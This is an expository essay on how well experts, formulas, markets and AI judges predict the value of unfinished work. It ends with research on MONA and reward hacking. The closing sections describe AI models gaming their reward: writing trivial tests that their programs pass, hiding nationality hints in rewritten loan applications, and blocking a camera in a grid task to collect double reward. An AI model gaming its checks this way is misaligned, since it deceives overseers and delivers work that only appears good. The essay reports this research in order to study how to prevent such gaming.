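Suppose a nurse scores five patients from 0 to 4 on mobility, appetite and breathing, with higher scores meaning better health. The rule adds the three scores. The doctor sees the same scores and usually goes by mobility, but she has just had a cheerful talk with patient D and moves him up a place. (All the figures are invented.)

| Patient | Mobility | Appetite | Breathing | Total | Doctor's rank | Rule's rank | Days lived |
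|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 35 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 90 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 55 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The doctor puts seven of the ten pairs in the right order. She overrates A, who can walk but can hardly breathe, and ranks D above C. The rule gets nine pairs right and is wrong only about A and D. Ranking the patients by mobility alone, which copies the doctor's usual habit, gets eight pairs right. It does better than the doctor because, although it also gives mobility too much weight, it isn't affected by the talk with D.

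### Why a copy of the judge can beat the judge

Such a copy is a formula fitted to the judge's own scores. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that these formulas are more accurate than the judges. Dawes calls the method bootstrapping and attributes its success to removing inconsistency, such as the effect of irrelevant details. Judges can still be more accurate than the formula if they know enough that it leaves out. For the code reviewer in the earlier lens model example, that would require C to be above about 0.25.

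In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test results to predict whether psychiatric patients would later be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. Formulas fitted to the psychologists' judgments were more accurate than 26 of the 29. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tested whether this accuracy depended on the psychologists' weights. They gave each cue a random weight, keeping only its direction (whether a higher score should raise or lower the prediction), and repeated this 10,000 times. They did the same for predictions about graduate students. The table shows each method's average correlation with the outcome. The last column covers formulas fitted to outcomes and tested on other cases.

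| Outcome (and judges) | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades (Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

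Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better, in every row. So the judges knew whether each cue predicted a better or worse outcome, but their views on which cues mattered most did not improve accuracy.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Dawes had the committee's ratings for only 23 students, so the 95% interval for the committee's correlation runs from −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the rule's 0.48. The committee had also admitted all 23, which narrows the range of its ratings.

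Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and statistical models of their judgments were right about 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios to reduce the effect of a few extreme values, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were based on. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right for about 80% of the firms. But Dawes picked that ratio knowing the results, and a real bank doesn't know beforehand that half the firms will fail.

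### Why equal weights do well

An equal-weight rule first puts the cues on a common scale, so that test scores in the hundreds don't swamp grades between 3 and 4, and then adds them. If M cues correlate with the outcome at r₁, r₂ and so on, and with one another at r̄ on average, the total's correlation with the outcome is:

r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

If three standardized cues each correlate with the outcome at 0.30 and with one another at 0.20, their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.90 / √4.2 = 0.44. The sum predicts better than any single cue because the cues' errors partly cancel out.

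Better weights often improve a formula only slightly. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate with each other at 0.50, the two formulas correlate at 0.93. Someone who gets the weights badly wrong therefore still ranks most cases much as the best formula would.

Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. Dawes estimates that researchers may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights. Goldberg's data had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score, and the fitted weights clearly predicted better than equal ones.

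### What the expert can still add

Critics point out that a formula can't take account of a rare but decisive fact. If it predicts that a patient will live for months, but she decided this morning to stop dialysis, the doctor should overrule it. However, people see too many exceptions. Suppose a rule is right about 70 of 100 patients, and four of its 30 errors involve a decisive fact. A doctor who overrules it in just those four cases raises the number of correct predictions to 74. If she also overrules it in 16 other cases, chosen no better than at random, she corrects about four more errors but spoils about 12 correct predictions, and the total falls to 66. Dawes reports that a hospital stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had found a psychologist who did better.

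Some cues, such as the state of the cells in a biopsy, are visible only to a trained person. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, and then rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, but a formula that combined the doctors' codings predicted it. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. The formula could not have replaced the doctors, because it relied on their codings.

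The objection that a rule may fail in new conditions is harder to answer. Dawes argues that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so experts would overtake formulas only if their own accuracy declined more slowly, and he knew of no evidence that it does. That is a fair reply about longer forecasts, but not about changed circumstances. A doctor can take a new treatment into account as soon as it arrives, while a formula fitted to old patients will be wrong until someone collects new data. Equal weights reduce this risk somewhat, since they don't depend on old data, but a cue can still lose its predictive value.

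### Rules for code and research

Hospitals can fit formulas to thousands of deaths, but few comparable outcomes exist for unfinished work. By Dawes's rule of thumb, the 43 research ideas that Si and colleagues had people carry out are enough for a formula with two cues. A formula with 12 code smells would need 180 to 240 cases. Simula's developers modified 298 files, which is enough by that rule, but all the files belonged to four systems. A formula fitted to them might reflect peculiarities of those systems rather than general properties of code.

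Dawes recommends equal weights for such situations and for outcomes nobody can measure yet, such as how a student's career will look in 20 years. People then need to know only which cues matter and in which direction. In software, even the direction can be doubtful. Long files took more effort to maintain, but System C took less effort than System D, even though its files were twice as long on average. If four uncorrelated cues each correlate with the outcome at 0.25, their total correlates with it at 0.50, but giving one cue the wrong sign lowers that correlation to 0.25.

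Cues in software can also conflict, as coupling and cohesion did for Simula's systems A and B. The choice of weights then matters much more. If two cues, X and Y, correlate at −0.50, the weighted sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at only 0.50, compared with 0.93 when the cues correlate at +0.50.

Reviewers could still score separate qualities, as Einhorn's doctors did, and let a rule combine the scores. This would correct one fault in Si and colleagues' first panel, whose overall scores hardly reflected feasibility. But it wouldn't have helped much with effectiveness, because the panel's forecasts of effectiveness were barely related to the later scores. The doctors' codings contained information that was missing from their overall ratings, but the panel may have had little information about effectiveness to begin with.

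A system can learn its own cues if it has enough outcomes to train on. The language model that beat the experts did this with 6,000 pairs of research ideas, using benchmark results that other researchers had already published. To build a similar system for predicting maintenance costs over ten years, someone would first have to record those costs for thousands of changes.

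## What improves these judgments

Few organisations can collect thousands of outcomes before they need a prediction, so most will keep relying on human judgment. Several methods can make that judgment more accurate, but each removes only a particular kind of error, and none can help people foresee a result if the work contains no sign of it.

### Feedback and practice

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. They compared their views in Kahneman and Klein (2009), *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and found that they mostly agreed. People can trust a professional's intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that cues the professional can notice help predict what happens later. The professional must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick,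 clear feedback.

An experienced fire commander meets both conditions, since burning buildings show signs before they collapse and the commander soon learns whether they did. A stock picker fails the first, because the price already reflects any public clue. But the evidence that some experts judge well is weaker than the evidence that others judge badly. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, which measures agreement rather than accuracy.

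Reviewers of long projects rarely meet the second condition. Suppose a reviewer scores 20 proposals a year, the funder backs five of them, and results take six years. After ten years she has scored 200 proposals and knows how 20 turned out. She doesn't know how the rejected ones would have turned out, and she has probably forgotten why she liked the funded ones. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that professionals get on their long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

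A code reviewer learns within minutes whether a change passes its tests. She may become just as confident in judging how easy the change will be to maintain, even though she gets less feedback on that. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others.

Feedback can also mislead people when their judgments influence the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor whose hunches about which patients would develop typhoid were often right. He checked by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he suspected. Similarly, a funder whose money makes its favourite projects succeed may become sure that it can predict success.

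Seeing many outcomes may not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges benefit more from learning how the cues relate to the outcomes. Kahneman and Klein give an example of how to find useful cues. Some nurses could tell that a newborn had a serious infection before blood tests detected it, but couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases, identified the signs they were using (a few were the opposite of the signs in adults), and turned these into a course for new nurses. A software firm could question its best reviewers in the same way, but it would still have to check their cues against maintenance records.

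### Pooling judges

Averaging several judges removes errors that they don't share. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ. The variance of their average error is then:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m judges with independent errors would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

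effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of n judges is worth n independent judges if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and only one if ρ is 1. In between, no panel can be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges. If ρ is 0.25, five judges are worth 2.5 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under four. These figures leave out any bias that affects every case, such as general optimism, which averaging doesn't reduce.

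Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gives an extreme example from A/B tests, in which a website shows each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and compares how many buy something or sign up. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests looked at 50 pairs of pages and predicted which version had won. Each side had won 25 times, and all the differences were statistically significant.

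The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, a kappa of −0.03 (with an interval from −0.24 to 0.17). But their average kappa with one another was 0.53. Dooskin puts ρ at 0.54, so the panel was worth:

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 1.8 judges

A majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Adding a hundred practitioners like these would have raised the panel's worth only to about 1.85.

Dooskin calculated ρ from the practitioners' votes, although the formula requires the correlation between their errors. For good judges, this would overstate ρ. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.64 because both are usually right. These practitioners were no better than chance, so almost all of their agreement was shared error and the two correlations are nearly the same.

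The study comes from Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of such tests, and its product looks better when human experts do badly. Dooskin discloses this conflict of interest and reports many failures of the company's own system. The sample is also only 50 pairs, so the practitioners' true accuracy could be as high as about 58%. However, Dooskin cites an independent survey in which more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 correct answers on eight real tests, which he describes as chance level.

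Averaging helped DellaVigna and Pope's experts far more than the web practitioners because the experts' errors partly cancelled out. The practitioners seem to have learned the same beliefs about what makes a good page, so averaging didn't cancel their mistakes.

A funder can't tell from agreement alone whether its reviewers' errors overlap, so it needs some cases with known results. If the errors do overlap, finding reviewers who make different errors helps more than adding similar ones. When errors correlate at 0.50, five reviewers are worth 1.7 independent reviewers, and doubling the panel raises this only to 1.8. Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.20 are worth 2.8.

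### Training, teams and superforecasters

A US intelligence research agency sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

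In the second year, the researchers also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, into teams of 12. The table shows second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Last week |
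|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The first week matters more for judging unfinished work because the outcome is further away. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a well-calibrated person who was always 64% sure would score 0.46, and one who was always 85% sure would score 0.25.

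Training takes the least time of these remedies. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. Working in teams helped more, but team members also learned how to criticise one another's reasoning constructively, so discussion alone may not explain the gain.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters held their accuracy two years in a row. Their lead can't be mainly luck, since lucky people would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. But because the researchers put them all in elite teams, nobody knows how well they would have done alone.

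Kahneman and Klein had listed long-term political forecasting among the tasks where skill can't develop. The tournaments show that some people can forecast politics a few months ahead, but the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the results don't contradict that claim.

Finding people who judge accurately requires many known outcomes. Mellers and colleagues could score first-year forecasters on up to 85 questions, although most answered only some of them. A reviewer who waits six years for the first results and then learns five a year would need 23 years to reach 85.

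### Markets on whether studies will replicate

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one token if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain by buying at 0.40, and her purchase raises the price. The price is therefore a forecast that gives more weight to people who are sure enough to bet more. Traders also lose tokens if they are carelessly wrong, unlike people answering a survey.

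*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers repeated published social science experiments. Before the results were public, academics estimated the chance that each finding would replicate, then traded in markets on whether it would. Replicating usually meant that the new study found a significant effect in the same direction. About half of the 103 findings replicated.

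| | All correct | Kappa | Correct when forecasting failure | Correct when forecasting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 73% | 0.46 | 28 of 31 | 47 of 72 |
| Average survey answer | 66% | 0.33 | 20 of 22 | 48 of 81 |

Both methods were much more accurate than guessing, but both overestimated how many findings would replicate, putting the share above 60%. Their forecasts of failure were therefore more reliable than their forecasts of success. An agency could use the forecasts of failure to decide which findings not to build on yet.

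It is less clear that the markets beat the simple average. The difference between 73% and 66% isn't statistically significant. The markets had a significantly smaller average absolute error (0.38 against 0.42), but that measure favours extreme forecasts. Someone who rightly believes the chance is 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48 if she forecasts 60%, but only 0.40 if she forecasts 100%. Gordon and colleagues found that market prices were more extreme than the survey averages, which may explain part of the advantage. Surveys are also much easier to run than markets.

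Later projects gave similar results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey averages at 0.26, though the intervals around both correlations are wide because there were only 28 studies. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports a far larger programme, in which markets were right about 78% of the time and structured discussion groups about 76%. These two percentages are slightly generous because each uses the measure on which that method did best.

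In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) compared groups of experts and novices and suggested that people can assess some findings without expertise.

All of these forecasters could see a finished study, including its sample size and the strength of its result. Gordon and colleagues found that the original p-values alone were related to whether a study replicated. Traders betting on research proposals would have no p-values to use, and a market can't combine knowledge that none of its traders have.

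### Structured scoring

Using a fixed rule to combine reviewers' scores for separate qualities removes some of the reviewers' inconsistency. The possible gain is moderate, about 0.09 in correlation if Karelaia and Hogarth's formulas are a guide. The organisation has to agree on the qualities first, and reviewers have to give more scores.

Klein developed the premortem, a more loosely structured method, for teams about to commit to a plan. The members imagine that the plan has failed badly, and each spends two minutes writing down why. They then read out their reasons, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for others to voice doubts. The exercise takes less than an hour, but Kahneman and Klein give no figures on whether it makes forecasts more accurate. It may be better at finding flaws than at correcting predicted completion dates, since about half of the thesis students finished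 later than even their worst-case predictions.

### Declining to judge

Judges who can skip hard cases will be more accurate on the rest if they can tell which cases are hard. The scientists in *SciPredict* could tell, but the web practitioners couldn't, and were right only 49% of the time even when they were highly confident.

Dooskin tried the same idea with an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, since superseded. The researchers asked it about each pair of pages 16 to 20 times and counted its answer only if at least 80% of the votes agreed. On tests with statistically significant results, this raised kappa from 0.11 to 0.31. But the system gave no answer on about half the tests, so the company would still have to run those.

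The gain may not be real, because the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.56 and this was one of four thresholds the researchers tried. When they required unanimous votes on 109 tests set aside for checking, the system answered 33 and had a kappa of −0.10. It was right on 76% of these, but always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 94%. The system gave the same answer every time on the 31 tests that an earlier run had also answered, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy.

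### Small trials

A trial replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, and even a rough trial can be as accurate as a good judge. If a trial measures the result that matters, its correlation with the true value is the square root of its reliability. To match a judge whose scores correlate with the true value at 0.39, a trial needs a reliability of 0.39² = 0.15, so 85% of the variation in its results could be noise. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the trial's noise, the best combination of the two correlates with the true value at 0.51.

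The main drawback of trials is the time they take. The research projects that Si and colleagues commissioned took 103 hours each, as long as about 190 of the first panel's reviews. Running trials in stages can save time. One of the replication projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled first used enough participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original. It collected more data only if that attempt failed, continuing until it could detect an effect half the size of the original.

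Because smaller effects need larger samples, the full sample is (0.75 / 0.50)² = 2.25 times the size of the first. If 60% of the findings pass at the first stage, the average sample is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1.5 times the size of the first, a third smaller than if every study used the full sample. Giving each finding two chances to pass lets slightly more false ones through.

Small trials also measure early results, which may not last, as with most of the gym programmes. If early and late results correlate at 0.50, a trial that correlates at 0.39 with the early result will usually correlate at about 0.20 with the late one. A short trial is most useful for forecasting ten years of maintenance if it includes the kind of work that will matter later, such as having a new programmer extend the code.

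### Help from AI systems

An AI assistant can point out flaws that reviewers missed, but it can also make them more confident without making them more accurate. In a 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised people's acceptance of the AI's answers by nine points but their accuracy by only five. Explanations that argued both for and against an answer raised accuracy by about seven points and left acceptance almost unchanged. The groups were so small that chance could explain these accuracy gains, but an assistant that argues both sides still seems the safer choice.

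Such help is only as good as the assistant, unless people can tell when the assistant is wrong. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' 2025 experiment couldn't at first, since they rated a misleading chatbot about as highly as an honest one. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become less watchful when an algorithm makes the decisions.

In the replication programme described by the Center for Open Science, none of three automated methods predicted the results consistently well, while the human groups were correct about three quarters of the time.

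A panel of AI judges has the same weakness as the web practitioners. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was worth 3.5 independent judges, and that using different model families or instruction styles didn't remove the shared errors. In Dooskin's tests, two different models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but with the real winners at only about 0.2.

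Human reviewers who consult the same AI assistant could lose their independence too. Suppose five reviewers' errors correlate at 0.20, which makes their average as accurate as that of 2.8 independent reviewers. If they all read the same AI assessment and the correlation rises to 0.50, the equivalent number falls to 1.7. The assistant would then have to reduce the variance of each reviewer's errors by 40% to keep the average as accurate as before. A manager can avoid some of this loss by collecting each reviewer's score before showing anyone the AI's assessment, and keeping both the scores and the assessment.

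## What selecting and training on these judgments achieves

Even with these methods, many judgments of unfinished work will correlate only weakly with the results. Such judgments are still useful for choosing among many candidates, but they become risky when the people or AI systems producing the work learn what the judge likes.

### The best-rated of ten

Suppose a funder has N proposals and backs the one with the highest score. If scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation r, then:

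expected true value of the winner = r × m(N)

The value is measured in standard deviations above the average proposal, and m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten proposals, m(10) is about 1.54.

| r | Winner's expected true value | Chance that the winner beats the average proposal | Shortfall if the funder takes the score at face value |
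|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 56% | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 68% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 80% | 0.77 |

A lottery would, on average, pick work of average value, so even a judge whose ratings correlate with long-run value at only 0.1 would do better. NIH panels' scores correlated with citations at only about 0.09 among funded grants. If the relation is linear, the best-scored of ten such grants would still earn roughly 80 more citations than the average one. Some of that difference may reflect the general rise in citations rather than the panels' foresight.

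Adding candidates can partly make up for a weak judge. With r = 0.3, the best of 100 proposals has an expected value of 0.75, almost as high as the best of ten chosen by a judge with r = 0.5. Adding proposals is easy if an AI system writes them, but the returns diminish. The best of 1,000 would reach only 0.97.

### Why the winner disappoints

The winner's score is 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its expected true value is r times that. A funder who treats the score as the true value should therefore expect a shortfall of (1 − r) × m(N). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this shortfall occurs even if the estimates are unbiased. A high score reflects both merit and lucky error, and choosing the highest score favours lucky errors.

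In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

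The shortfalls in the table apply when the scores vary as much as the true values. If each score is instead the true value plus an independent error, the scores vary more and the shortfall is larger. With r = 0.3 and ten proposals, the shortfall is 1.54 × (1/0.3 − 0.3) = 4.67 standard deviations of true value.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with what one expected beforehand. For the funder, this means multiplying each standardised score by r. If r is the same for every proposal, this removes the average disappointment but doesn't change which proposals the funder chooses. It can change the choice if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a proposal that scores 2.0 with a judge whose r is 0.2 has an expected value of 0.4, which is lower than the 0.6 expected for a proposal that scores 1.0 with a judge whose r is 0.6.

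Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the procedure kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. These questions replace a judge, but the statistics are similar. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those 16 than on the 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

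Their experiments also show why the best of several candidates may not be worth adopting. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the new versions improved on the current one, so the best of four was often just the least harmful. If measurement errors are independent, the best rule for a single round is to accept a change only when:

measured gain > −(average true effect) × (error variance / variance of true effects)

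Suppose the average change lowers accuracy by 2 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 6. A change should then be accepted only if its measured gain exceeds 2 × 36/9 = 8 points. However, over a whole run, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably beat accepting every apparent gain. Rescoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average exaggeration of the gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

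### When producers control the cue

The judge's errors discussed so far were accidental, so authors could not exploit them, but when errors follow a surface cue, authors can supply more of that cue. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of a proposal's quality and its polish, and polish contributes nothing to the result. If quality and polish vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the score correlates with quality at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

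| | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Best of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Best of 10, after all authors add polish | 3.68 | −0.41 | 4.09 |

Choosing from 1,000 proposals instead of ten roughly doubles the winner's quality, but its useless polish rises just as much. In the last row, the people writing proposals have noticed what the reviewer likes. Each adds three units of polish, and the time spent on each unit lowers the proposal's quality by half a unit. Each unit still raises the score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so they all have a reason to add it. The winner now scores much higher than the best of ten did before, but its quality is lower than the average proposal's was.

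The score still correlates with quality at 0.71 because every author made the same change. A funder who checked only whether the reviewer could tell good proposals from bad ones would notice nothing wrong. Stronger competition would give authors more reason to add polish.

Training an AI system on the scores can have the same effect, because it shifts everything the system produces towards whatever scored well. This may be why people in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues approved more wrong answers after the system was trained.

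A judge who is accurate on ordinary work may not be accurate on work that someone has optimised for a high score. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme mathematical example, in which a model predicts the outcomes of treatments numbered from 0 to 1 and is accurate on average. If treatment 0.9 is the best, the treatment with the highest prediction has a predicted outcome 95% as good as the best treatment's actual outcome, but its own actual outcome is zero. The highest prediction is in a region with little data, where the model is badly wrong.

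### Rewarding each step by its forecast value

MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, rewards each step an AI system takes according to an overseer's forecast of its long-run value. This limits what the system can gain from a flawed measure, because it gains nothing by using one step to make later rewards easier to earn, a strategy called multi-step reward hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on programming problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model since superseded. The model first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't told to grade how well they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

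Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using exactly the same grades and rewards. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. For example, a test might check that an empty list gives zero, and the program would always return zero. These models earned high rewards but did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA models did better on the thorough tests, despite earning lower rewards.

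The same rewards can lead to different behaviour under ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. The grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. As an invented example, suppose thorough tests get a grade of 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the weighted grade to the program's reward, so it favours trivial tests (0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08) over thorough ones (0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69). MONA uses only the grade to reward the first step, writing the tests, so it favours thorough ones.

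This works only if the grader scores thorough tests at least slightly higher than trivial ones. Daniel Filan raised this objection when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, for the podcast AXRP. If a grader scored only correctness, trivial tests would do as well as thorough ones, and MONA wouldn't discourage them. Lindner replied that the grader probably favored comprehensive tests somewhat despite its instructions, much as a person would find ten trivial tests odd. The researchers hadn't tested a grader that scored only correctness, so the result is evidence that a little foresight can be enough, but not that MONA works without any.

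### Why the overseer shouldn't check the outcome

An overseer could make better forecasts by seeing what happens next, but this can bring the problem back. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality without mentioning it, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but MONA didn't. The hints returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based the overseer's approval on whether its decision was right.

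The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues has a serious drawback. Showing judges simulated consequences protects shoppers from a persuasive chatbot, but it can reward a system for setting up a good-looking result in a way nobody would accept.

An overseer who never sees the outcome can still cause this problem by predicting it too well. Farquhar and colleagues note that traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden hints, correctly expect a high reward and so give the step a high price. The danger comes from an overseer who foresees the good result but not how the system will get it. Filan points out that an overseer who sees neither the hints nor their benefit does no harm, and one who sees both can object.

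### The 2026 reproduction

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced a perfect overseer with one that had to learn. In the simulation, an agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then earn a double reward by pushing both in.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
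|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data released with the original study and ran new training only for the third. The learned overseer consisted of two simple statistical models. One estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it would lead to hacking. The reward was the first estimate minus the second.

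The result is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer keeps a system safe. The agent presumably failed at the task about 88% of the time, and an agent that rarely gets a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat. Its training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so longer training might have produced more intended behaviour or more hacking. The overseer had also learned from examples of the hack it was meant to discourage, and nobody could provide such examples for a hack they hadn't noticed. Most settings had only one run, and the 11.9% figure comes from the best of them, so it may be slightly too high.

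Farquhar and colleagues had earlier added random errors to the perfect overseer's forecasts in the same grid. With larger errors, the agent had to consider rewards several steps ahead to do well, but when it looked too far ahead, it started hacking again. Very noisy forecasts also led to more hacking than no forecasts, although without forecasts the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task.

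These overseers were language models in the programming and loan experiments and calculated values or simple statistical models in the grid, so none was human. The tasks were also short, with two steps in the language-model experiments and at most 50 moves in the grid. Lindner told Filan that the biggest gap was the lack of realistic demonstrations, and that nobody would build a coding agent the way the researchers did.

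### Whether the loss of capability is worth it

A system trained on approval can still do better than the people who approve its steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each possible step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. The system always takes the step after which the expert would do best, and these small improvements add up.

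Even weak forecasts can add up to a large advantage over many steps. Suppose a system chooses among ten possible steps 20 times, the overseer's forecasts correlate with progress at 0.3, and the errors are independent. On average, the total progress would exceed that of random choices by about 9.2 standard deviations of a single step's progress, compared with 30.8 for perfect forecasts. The system would beat a series of random choices about 93% of the time. If the overseer's errors come from the same misleading cue every time, however, the system will make the same mistake at all 20 steps.

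Lindner expects the loss to be tolerable because people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. He often sees a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea he would never have had. But Si and colleagues found almost no relation between reviewers' scores for such ideas and the later results, so he may not recognise great proposals as well as he thinks. Judging is probably easier than producing when the judge can check the work, as with a short proof.

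Filan suggested measuring the lost capability with the board game Go, by training a program on a strong amateur's evaluations of positions and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. He thinks a judge who looks about ten moves ahead could come to appreciate many of the surprising opening moves that Go programs have discovered. If so, giving overseers more time would recover some of the lost capability.

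Whether to accept the rest of the loss depends on how much harm a hidden hack could do. Suppose ordinary training produces a system worth 10 units a year and MONA produces one worth 6. If a hack would do 100 units of harm, MONA is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 4 percentage points. If a hack would do only 5 units of harm, the reduction would have to exceed 80 points. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix those systems' failures. They recommended it for far more capable systems, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.
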